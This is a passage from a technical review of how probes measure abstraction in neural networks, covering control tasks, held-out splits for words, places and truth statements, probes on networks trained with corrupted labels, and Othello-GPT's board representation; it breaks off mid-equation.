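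They first trained small ResNets on Shapes3D pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, which also varied in object size, object orientation and room colours. The effects were in the direction the theory predicted. Networks with larger initial weights reached a lower peak abstraction during training. Networks with more layers ended with a more abstract code, and in the deepest network abstraction increased from layer to layer. Each result is an average over 20 training runs. In a simple convolutional network, abstraction rose, then fell and levelled off well below 1.

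All of these networks trained on all four combinations of shape and colour, so their scores describe how they organised familiar objects, not where they would have placed a withheld combination. The ten-object test of O'Reilly and colleagues measured the latter. The two can differ, as they did in the ResNets of the previous section that trained on only some combinations.

Yang and colleagues tested whether removing a nonlinear function from pretrained models makes the code more abstract. Each of DINOv3's 24 blocks contains GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. For one block at a time, they replaced GELU with a function that leaves its input unchanged, then measured the block's output for the same cubes and spheres. In every block, the abstraction of shape increased or stayed the same.

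They did the same in the last block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, with language as the property. For each of 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, they took 80 words and their translations and calculated the step from each word to its translation. The abstraction score was the average cosine between these steps. Removing the nonlinear function raised the score for all 18 pairs, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average.

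They also fitted probes to identify a word's language, training on 40 word pairs and testing on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. It improved or stayed the same for 17 of the 18 language pairs, and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for French and Spanish. Each test contained 80 words, so that decrease is one word, and the average improvement is less than one word per test. The 18 results are not independent, since 15 of the pairs include English. The consistent direction supports the theory, but the effect on probes is very small.

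A probe can be 94% accurate with an abstraction score of only 0.2 because the score compares individual words, whose steps differ for many reasons. Averaging removes most of these differences. If all the steps are equally long and have an average cosine of 0.207, the means of two separate sets of 40 steps have a cosine of about 0.91. Removing the nonlinear function raises this only to about 0.93, which may be why the probes hardly improved. Before comparing scores from different studies, we therefore need to check whether each score compares single examples or averages.

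### From V4 to IT in the macaque

The theory predicts that abstraction increases towards the later layers when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Yang and colleagues looked for this pattern in public recordings from two macaques, comparing V4 with a later area, the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They chose four categories of object, boats, tables, fruits and animals, that differ in two properties. Only animals and tables have limbs or legs, and only animals and fruits are natural rather than artificial.

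The recordings covered 168 sites in IT but only 88 in V4, so the researchers repeatedly drew 88 of the IT sites at random to make the comparison fair. Abstraction was higher in IT by 0.68 for both properties, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The researchers also fitted probes on one pair of categories and tested them on the other. For example, they might fit a probe for limbs on tables and boats, then test it on animals and fruits.

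| Property | Accuracy on the other pair, V4 | Accuracy on the other pair, IT |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs | 37% | 60% |
| Naturalness | 39% | 66% |

The probes transferred better in IT, but not very well. Much of the difference between the areas comes from V4, where accuracy was below the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the steps point in partly opposite directions in V4, so what distinguishes a table from a boat there also tends to distinguish a fruit from an animal. If the scores for both properties are negative, the interaction must be stronger than either property, which means that V4 mainly separates boats and animals from tables and fruits. This grouping has no obvious meaning, but it could reflect a simple visual feature that boats and animals share in these pictures.

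The higher scores in IT fit the theory's prediction, but they also fit most other accounts of the visual pathway, in which later areas depend less on such features. The evidence also comes mostly from one monkey, because the other contributed only 18 of the V4 sites. The analysis used a single set of four categories, so we can't tell how much the size of the difference depends on the choice of categories. Repeating it with others would show whether scores in V4 are usually negative or whether boats and animals are a special case.

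## Words and places in language models: probes that learn the answers themselves

With images, researchers can withhold an object from the probe by leaving out pictures of it. This is harder with ordinary text because the same common words appear in nearly every passage. If a probe is trained on some sentences and tested on others, most of the test words will also have been in the training sentences, so the probe could score well by memorizing one answer per word. Researchers who probe language models therefore had to work out how much of a good score comes from the model and how much from the probe.

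### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can store. Their probes identified each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 possible labels such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random label from the same set. If "apple" drew the label for past-tense verbs, then every "apple" in the text counted as one. ELMo's training had nothing to do with these labels, so a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and storing its label.

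Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, with weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
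| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real labels. But their results on the random labels show that they can memorise almost anything, which could easily account for the gain. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Making the probes smaller reduced memorisation and barely lowered accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

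The control also changed how two of ELMo's layers compared. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech.

Selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, which may differ from how much it did memorise. In the constructed example, a probe can fit any labels for the ninety trained objects on either code A or the joined code, so its selectivity is 0 on both. Yet it can read the withheld objects only from the joined code. A control task can show that a high score is weak evidence, but it can't distinguish these two codes.

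### Whether a probe should be bad at memorising

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to choosing probes for their selectivity. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is our uncertainty about the label before we see the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy, the loss that fitting minimises, is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so a deliberately weak one underestimates the information.

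They also asked why memorisation should count against a probe, since remembering individual words is part of knowing a language. They considered the random labels unlike any real linguistic task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it has one fixed label. The best solution to such a task is a look-up table that returns the stored label for any word seen in training and the most common label for the rest.

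The argument about memory is only partly convincing, because either the network or the probe could have done the memorising. A network that has learned word by word which words are nouns does encode something about the language, and a probe that can't memorise much might miss it. But Hewitt and Liang created the random labels after ELMo was trained, so only the probe could have memorised those.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded from their definition that if every sentence produces different activity vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. We would then learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. Networks can still differ in how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define this ease properly, though they did not do so themselves. One practical way to measure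 it is to test a simple probe on words or objects withheld from it.

As an alternative control, they compared each network vector with a fixed vector for the same word from a system called fastText. The fixed vector reflects which words tend to occur nearby in a large body of text, and is the same in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fixed vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits, and vectors from BERT, a 2018 language model, reduced it to 0.23. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages tested. In the other six, the estimated gain was zero or slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates must reflect the difficulty of fitting a good probe on limited data.

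### What else affects control accuracy

A control task is meant to measure how much the probe learns by itself, assuming that a network cannot contain random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption by running the same control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If accuracy on the random labels depended only on the probe, it would be the same for both models.

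| Method | Real labels, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, trained GPT-2 | Real labels, random weights | Random labels, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Both probes memorised the random labels much more easily from the trained network than from the untrained one, probably because the trained network's activity makes words easier to tell apart. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results had already suggested this, since the control accuracy of their linear probe differed by about six points between ELMo's two layers. In their tests, however, random labels were slightly easier to learn from a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers than from the trained model. The two comparisons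 may have gone in opposite directions because that version kept ELMo's trained vectors for individual words, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

The third method in the table learns an input that makes GPT-2 itself produce the label, instead of fitting a separate classifier. It has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points. It is also the best of the three at the random-network control, which favours methods that do poorly with a random network, because its 13.1% accuracy is barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common label. Two standard controls can therefore rank the same methods in opposite orders. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on a single layer. Across layers or networks, a difference in selectivity may come from how easily a probe can recognise the words.

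### Keeping test words out of the probe's training

A more direct remedy is to split the data by word, so that all occurrences of a word fall in the same set, either fitting or test. Labels memorized for the fitting words then don't help on the test words, and a probe trained on random labels would score at chance. This is the same design as withholding objects from the probe. The test words are new to the probe but not to the language model, whose training data probably contained most of them many times.

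*A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021) used an early version of this test, comparing probes' scores on words they had and hadn't been trained on. The linear probes read grammatical features such as gender, number and tense from a multilingual version of BERT. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar words was largest for Spanish and Afrikaans, the languages with the most training words, as we would expect if more data led to more memorising. Some Hebrew and Turkish probes did better on unfamiliar words than on familiar ones.

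A gap of this kind can reflect differences between the two sets of words as well as memorisation. Pronouns and articles are so common that they nearly always occur in the fitting set, so the unfamiliar words in a normal text are mostly rarer nouns, verbs and adjectives. These may be harder or easier to label for reasons unrelated to the probe's memory. Withholding words at random makes the two sets more alike.

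Shapiro and colleagues also tested their probes on six languages that they had not used to fit them. Nouns transferred relatively well, and verbs slightly less well. Adjectives did much worse in Chinese, Tagalog and Yoruba. BERT's training had included all six languages, so the result suggests that it represents nouns similarly across languages but adjectives differently in some of them. Testing a probe only on new words in its own language would not have revealed this.

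### Counting letters in unfamiliar words

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used a split by word to study language models' well-known difficulty with counting letters. They asked models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families how often a letter occurs in a word, such as how many p's there are in "apple". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, while the Llama models spread their answers fairly evenly.

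The researchers then fitted a linear probe for each letter at each layer, using up to 1,000 words for each possible count, and tested it on different words. From the activity at the end of the word, the probes got the count right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model. Accuracy was lower at the end of the whole question, where the model has to answer, and for one Qwen model it stayed below 80% there. Datta and colleagues also traced the probability of each answer through the layers and found that the last layers lower the probability of the correct one. This is another case where a probe can read information that the network does not use properly.

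They argue that they need no control task, because a probe that had memorised whole words would be guessing on new ones. This is correct, but a probe could also memorise parts of words. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and different words can end in the same fragment. A probe could store the number of p's in each fragment and add up the counts, much as a probe on code B adds one term for each pattern. It would then succeed on new words even if the model had no general representation of spelling.

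A second test by Datta and colleagues deals with most of this problem. The probe had to predict the count within a single token, and no token appeared in both the training and test sets. In the early layers of the same Qwen model, its accuracy was over 90%. Some doubt remains because a model's vocabulary often contains near-duplicates, such as "apple" with and without a capital letter, and the split could put one in each set. Keeping all forms of a word in the same set would make the test stricter.

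Comparing the probes' 80% directly with the models' 33% would also be misleading, because the number of counts a probe had to distinguish, including zero, depended on the letter. Very few words have two q's, so a probe for q may only have to tell words with one q from words with none, and guessing would score 50% on that task. The probes' success is still good evidence that the layers represent spelling in a form that extends to words outside the fitting set, though it is less certain how precisely the layers represent higher counts.

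### Placing cities on a map

Place names raise a similar problem at a higher level, because a probe can avoid memorising any single name and still memorise the group it belongs to. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through Llama 2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the activity at the last token of each name and fitted latitude and longitude by ridge regression:

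$$\hat W = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y.$$

Each row of $A$ is the activity for one place, the matching row of $Y$ holds its coordinates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. On places left out of the fitting, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. More flexible probes raised $R^2$ by at most 0.02.

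Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could do this well even if the model had no map at all. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, using a separate feature $f_c$ for each country $c$ that is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. The probe can then predict

$$\text{latitude} = \sum_c \ell_c f_c,$$

where $\ell_c$ is the average latitude of the country's places in the fitting set. This puts every French town in the middle of France. The position of France comes from the coordinates that the researchers supplied, so the map would be in the probe's weights. A random split can't detect this, because nearly every country has places in both sets. We could detect it with a control task that moves each country to a random location. A probe on separate country features would learn the scrambled map just as easily as the real one.

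Recognising the country is enough for a very high score. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) calculated that placing every test item at the average position of its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, both higher than the score of any Llama 2 probe. Random splits have nevertheless remained in use. For example, *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) followed the same strategy on nearly the same places, keeping 20% of them for testing.

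### Withholding countries and continents

Gurnee and Tegmark tested for a map in the model by fitting new probes with one whole country left out at a time. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs and periods of time. The probes for time predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when newspaper headlines appeared. They measured the proximity error, the share of items whose predictions land closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Random predictions give 0.5. The table shows the results for the largest model.

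| Items | What they withheld | Error with a random split | Error with the group withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | A state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | A borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | A century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | A decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | A year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

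The error for places worldwide more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. This rules out the simplest version of the country explanation, in which each country has its own independent feature. A probe never fitted on France would then have no weight for France's feature, as with the silent units in code A, and would do no better than chance there. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probes put withheld countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong absolute position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into ours.

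They also acknowledge that the result may have another explanation, because the model may have features for larger groups, such as regions or continents. When France is withheld, the probe still learns from Belgium, Spain and Switzerland, and any feature these countries share with France will move its prediction towards western Europe. Similarly, a withheld century has neighbours on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate between them, which may be why withholding one made so little difference.

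Barenholtz therefore withheld one whole continent at a time, out of five. Every representation tested then had a negative $R^2$, including those from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from Pythia, a smaller language model. For these two models and for fixed word vectors such as fastText's, $R^2$ ranged from −0.94 to −0.22, compared with 0.48 to 0.89 with random splits.

These figures look worse than they are, because withholding a continent biases even a probe that has no information about it. Suppose there are five continents with equally many places, and the average position of the withheld one lies a distance $d$ from the average of all five. The average of the other four then lies $d/4$ on the opposite side. An uninformed probe predicts that average and misses by $1.25d$. If all the variation in position were between continents, its $R^2$ would be $1 - 1.25^2$, or about −0.56, and with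 less variation between continents it would be closer to 0. A negative value in this test therefore means that the probe failed to locate the missing continent, but its predictions may still have contained some information about the direction. Gurnee and Tegmark's finding about relative positions is compatible with that. Their error measure also compares each prediction with those for other places, which makes it less strict than $R^2$.

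Probes for time extended slightly better than probes for location. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five consecutive periods of equal size and withheld one period at a time. The $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with −0.11 for GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors. An uninformed probe would probably score well below zero here too, so even the fixed vectors seem to carry some information about the withheld periods.

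Fixed vectors also did surprisingly well with the random split. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors trained separately for each Wikipedia article reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama 2 on the same places. The article vectors had an advantage, because each belongs to a known place, while a language model has to identify the place from its name. But they show that much of the geography can be recovered from the words and links that appear near mentions of a place. Llama 2 was more precise, with a typical error of 758 kilometres against 2,448.

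The original probes give less clear evidence about whether Llama 2 represents positions within a country. Their predictions for places in the same country correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its country raised the $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 or more. But when Barenholtz removed everything in the activity that a linear map could predict from the country and fitted new probes to the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probes probably captured little of this information because differences between countries account for about 96% of the variation in the coordinates, so fitting mainly reduces errors about the country. The layer therefore contains information about location beyond the country, although the new probes could be predicting the finer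 positions by mapping features for provinces or cities to coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark also withheld types of place from the probe's training data, such as natural features like lakes. For the largest model, the proximity error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. Within regions the probe was trained on, the model therefore seems to encode location in mostly the same way for different types of place. The failures on continents concern a different kind of generalisation, from those regions to new ones.

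### Truth and emotion on new subject matter

Researchers have applied the same design to probes for whether a statement is true. A probe fitted on statements about cities might have learned something specific to geography, so they test it on statements about another subject. The online report *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 linear probes for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, fitted with eight methods on 18 sets of questions and statements. The subjects included product reviews, science questions and which of two numbers is larger.

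The measure was recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe fitted directly on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%, and the best recovered 92.8% on average. These percentages make the probes look somewhat better than they are, because the measure doesn't correct for guessing. If the best direct probe is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, guessing recovers 53%, and a probe needs only 76% accuracy to recover 80%. Still, the best probe did much better than guessing, which suggests that the representations of truth for statements on different subjects overlap considerably.

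The best probe used only the difference between the average activity for true and false statements. A method that also corrects for how activity varies within each class transferred worst, although it worked well on the subject it was fitted to. This correction can make a probe rely on details of one dataset that are absent from another. In the colour experiments of Savietto and colleagues, the difference between averages also worked best beyond the original pictures.

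Other results are less favourable. Barenholtz cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which truth probes failed to generalise in basic ways, and a 2026 experiment in the same paper shows that shared vocabulary can explain success on new topics. Sofroniew and colleagues had reported directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, using stories written without naming the emotion. Barenholtz took stories that another model had written to the same instructions and replaced the language model's activity with averages of fixed word vectors. On withheld topics, this method picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% by chance. Stories about grief share many words even when they never use the word "grief", so a direction can extend to new topics even if no network processes the story.

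This objection has less force against truth probes, at least for simple statements. A linear probe on an average of word vectors scores a statement by adding up one term per word, so "Paris is in France" and "Berlin is in Germany" get the same total score as "Paris is in Germany" and "Berlin is in France". The probe therefore cannot rate both true statements above both false ones. A probe that sorts such statements correctly must use something the network computed from the combination of city and country.

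### Novel nouns without an example

When a network itself fails on new items, we also need to check that the items had a correct answer it could have found. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Jon-Paul Cacioli trained small language models on sentences with invented words, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Each of 32 nouns always appeared with the same shape word ("mundi" for "blicket"), while the words for colour and texture varied. A learner could notice that things with the same name always have the same shape, as young children do when they learn the names of objects.

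The models chose the right shape for every trained noun, and the probe mentioned earlier read the shape from the sixth layer with 99.2% accuracy. The models stayed at chance when they had to choose, for each of eight novel nouns, between the shape word Cacioli had assigned to it and another shape word. Cacioli interprets this as a failure to learn the general rule about shape.

But the novel nouns had never appeared with any shape, and the test gave no example, so it broke the condition that the training data must determine the answer. A child who knows that names go with shapes still can't guess the shape of a "zull" without having seen one. No learner could expect to score above chance, so the result is not evidence that the models failed to learn the rule. Tests with children avoid this problem by showing the child one named object and asking which other objects have the same name.

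A smaller follow-up did provide an example. After the models read "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", the average rank of the correct shape word for "zull" among the ten shape words improved from 5.65 to 4.28. However, it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different novel noun. The models apparently became more likely to repeat a shape word they had just read, whatever the noun.

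This test had a correct answer, but it may have been unfair to the models. The input vectors for the novel nouns had never been trained, and in the sixth layer the activity for different novel nouns was almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.999. When Cacioli replaced those vectors with ones from trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735. If a model's activity for "zull" is almost the same as for any other new noun, the model has no way to attach a shape to one of them. A fairer test would first train the novel nouns' input vectors on sentences that don't mention shape, then give one example and ask for the shape.

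The 99.2% may also partly reflect the probe recognising each noun and storing its shape. Cacioli compared it with probes fitted on shuffled labels, which scored 11.5%, but this rules out memorising nouns only if each noun kept a single label after shuffling, as in Hewitt and Liang's control. The probe used 80 test items and 32 nouns, and cross-validation fitted it on two thirds of the items at a time. If the items were spread evenly over the nouns and divided at random, about 80% of held-out items would share a noun with the fitting set, and stored answers plus guessing would score about 82%. The probe scored close to that in the first layer, at 83% to 87%, so most of its success there could come from recognising nouns. The higher score in the sixth layer suggests that nouns with the same shape had become more alike by then. Dividing the items by noun would test this, because the probe would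 have to read the shape of trained nouns that it had never been fitted on.

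## Networks trained on wrong labels, and what a linear probe misses

Hewitt and Liang gave random labels to a probe to find out how much it could memorise. Researchers can also train the network itself on wrong labels, which it has to memorise, and then use probes to test whether its hidden layers still contain anything more general.

In an early experiment with wrong labels, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) trained standard networks on randomly labelled images and left every other setting unchanged. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and they also fitted sets in which only some labels were wrong. As the share of wrong labels grew, their error on new images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose towards the 90% expected from guessing. The same networks do well on new images when the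 training labels are correct, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats as a puzzle.

The errors on new images may occur because memorising destroys the useful information in the hidden layers, or because the information survives there but the output weights fail to use it. For some years nobody used probes to find out which, perhaps because Alain and Bengio had warned that probe measurements would be "entirely meaningless" for models that can fit random labels.

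### Two probes built from corrupted labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained eight combinations of network and image set at several levels of label corruption. At the 80% level, each training label had an 80% chance of being replaced by a random class. The random class is sometimes the right one, so with ten classes about 72% of the labels end up wrong. Most networks learned to reproduce at least 95% of the labels they received.

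Ketha and Ramaswamy's probe, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC), describes each class by a set of directions in a hidden layer. To find a class's directions, they take the activity vectors of all training images with that label, add the negative of each vector, and calculate the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. They keep enough components to cover 99% of the variation. MASC projects a new image's vector $h$ onto the space spanned by each class's components and chooses the class whose projection makes the smallest angle with $h$.

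A follow-up by Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, proved that MASC is not a linear probe. The cosine of the angle is the length of the projection divided by the length of $h$. Since the length of $h$ is the same for every class, the smallest angle belongs to the class with the longest projection. MASC therefore chooses the class $c$ with the largest value of

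$$\sum_{j} (h \cdot p_j^c)^2,$$

where $p_j^c$ is the $j$th component for class $c$. The activities enter as squares, so MASC is a quadratic probe and its boundaries are curved.

The follow-up introduced a linear alternative called VeLPIC (Vector Linear Probe Intermediate-layer Classifier). It keeps only the first component of each class and reverses its sign if the training vectors of that class point the other way on average. This gives one vector $v_c$ per class, and VeLPIC chooses the class with the largest $v_c \cdot h$. VeLPIC uses the same formula as a linear probe without constants, but it doesn't adjust the weights to reduce errors.

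Both probes are trained on the same corrupted labels as the network. The test images have correct labels and belong to the trained classes, but the images themselves are new to the network and the probes.

### Accuracy at each level of corruption

The table compares the network's accuracy on new images with MASC's on the best layer. Each cell gives the network's percentage first and MASC's second.

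| Network and images | 20% corrupted | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 87 / 97 | 73 / 96 | 54 / 95 | 32 / 83 |
| Convolutional network, items of clothing | 78 / 84 | 61 / 82 | 43 / 80 | 26 / 74 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 60 / 62 | 46 / 49 | 31 / 39 | 18 / 29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67 / 67 | 52 / 62 | 34 / 58 | 20 / 44 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 28 / 38 | 21 / 31 | 10 / 16 | 3 / 5 |

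VeLPIC, a linear probe, often did better than MASC, a quadratic one, especially at high levels of label corruption. This is surprising, because a quadratic probe can draw more kinds of boundary.

Such probes tolerate wrong labels partly because the errors average out. At 80% corruption with ten equally common classes, the images labelled "cat" are 28% cats and 8% each of the other nine classes. If the layer is unaffected by the wrong labels, the average vector for the label "cat" is 0.2 times the true average for cats plus 0.8 times the average for all images. The difference between the averages for two labels is then a fifth as long as with correct labels, but it points in the same direction. VeLPIC's vectors are usually close to these averages in layers whose activities are never negative. In the 2025 paper, a probe that picked the nearest class average did about as well as MASC.

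A standard linear probe lacks this protection because it is trained to reproduce the wrong labels. It can do so from the last hidden layer, because the network's own linear output weights already do. When Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted standard probes, most networks had at least one or two layers where the probe's accuracy on new images rose and fell with the network's. At high label corruption, VeLPIC almost always beat these probes late in training.

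### How much the network contributed

The network's accuracy on new images rises in the first rounds of training, peaks, and then drops as the network memorises the wrong labels. In most of the networks, MASC's accuracy peaks at about the same time but then drops less and levels off. The useful information in the hidden layers is therefore mostly left over from early training. For handwritten digits at 80% corruption, stopping training at the peak gives a network with over 90% accuracy, better than the 83% that MASC recovers later.

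Some of the information doesn't come from training. When Ketha and Ramaswamy applied MASC to untrained networks, it beat the trained networks' own output at all but the lowest levels of corruption. So the gaps in the table don't by themselves show that a network learned something general and kept it. Probes must also do better on trained layers than on untrained ones. They usually did, but at 80% corruption MASC did better on the untrained version of the digit network, so its 83% there is not evidence of anything the network learned. VeLPIC gives stronger support because it did better on the trained network's best layer than on the untrained network's in every case except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, at 80% corruption.

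The linear probe falls short mainly on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. MASC did best on two early layers with 16,384 units each, where VeLPIC was much worse and standard linear probes did worse still at high corruption. These layers may contain the information in a form that linear probes can't extract, but the network may have learned little of it. At high corruption, MASC was more accurate on these layers before training than the network itself ever became, and on the earlier layer its accuracy hardly changed during training. Much of MASC's accuracy may come from applying a quadratic probe to a wide layer that still resembles the input image.

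The best evidence that a network holds both memorised labels and general knowledge comes from changing its output weights. Because VeLPIC is linear, Ketha and Ramaswamy could replace the output weights with VeLPIC's vectors for the last hidden layer and set the biases to zero. In most networks, making this change late in training immediately improved accuracy on new images, while accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell to roughly the share of those labels that were correct. The same layer can therefore support either memorised answers or classes that extend to new images, depending on the output weights. The replacement did not work for ResNet-18 at lower corruption, where the last hidden layer offered no improvement over the network's own output.

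Accuracy on new images often declined again when training on the corrupted labels continued after the replacement. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson et al., 2021) also found that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers and that the early layers change very little.

### Correct answers behind memorised wrong ones

These image experiments test whether general information survives for new images. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the examples whose wrong answers a network had memorised. They trained small language models from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions that require combining two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In each task, 5% of the training answers were wrong. The models learned to reproduce nearly all the wrong answers but still answered new questions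 almost perfectly.

Early in training, the addition model gave the correct answer even for sums whose training answers were wrong. Its accuracy on these sums reached nearly 100% by step 4,000, although it had never seen their correct answers. It switched to the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

To see whether the trained model still computed the correct sum, Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to the activity of earlier layers. They avoided a linear probe because it could do well by memorising which first digit goes with each pair of leading digits. At layer 2, the logit lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

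The 50% may come from an unfinished calculation. Adding the two leading digits without any carry from the other digits gives the right first digit about half the time. But a model that only looked up its memorised answers would not need even this partial sum.

For the questions about people, a linear probe on layer 5 found the correct answer to more than 30% of the wrongly labelled questions, where chance would give 5%. Du and colleagues also removed the directions that identify the intermediate person, such as Adam's mentor, which made the memorised answers less likely but harmed the answers to new questions more. The model therefore seems to rely partly on the correct reasoning when it gives the memorised wrong answers. At most 10% of the answers in these experiments were wrong, and Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse at higher levels.

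In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a general rule in networks trained with far more label noise. The networks learned addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero at 113. They were trained on half of all pairs of numbers and tested on others, so the test items were new combinations of familiar numbers. In networks trained on correct labels, each hidden unit's weights rise and fall like a wave as the numbers increase. When 80% of the labels were wrong, Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit's output weights and the matching waves in its input weights. The filtered network was almost perfect on the new pairs, while the part they removed could still reproduce many of the wrong labels.

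The positions of the waves matched each other in the way an exact solution requires. Filtering alone would not produce this match, which is evidence that the rule was already in the network, even though choosing the filter relies on knowing what the solution looks like. Selecting whole units instead of filtering recovered much less of the rule, so the rule and the memorised answers share the same units.

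Memorisation and abstraction can therefore coexist in one network, as in the joined code of the constructed example. A network that learns to reproduce wrong labels must have memorised them, but it may still have a general code.

### The Othello board

In some of these networks, MASC found information that linear probes missed. A well-known example of a missed representation comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and turn over those they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves. It learned to predict legal next moves without seeing a board, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

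They fitted probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of tiles, only slightly better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represents the board, it does so nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but labelled the discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. They did this because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. In their tests, the best linear accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of a nonlinear probe for colour. Shifting the network's activations along the new probe's directions also changed the predicted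 moves to fit the altered board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes can read the board with these labels, even in a single-layer version of the network.

To see why colour is harder, let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's. The disc's colour is then

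$$k = t\,m,$$

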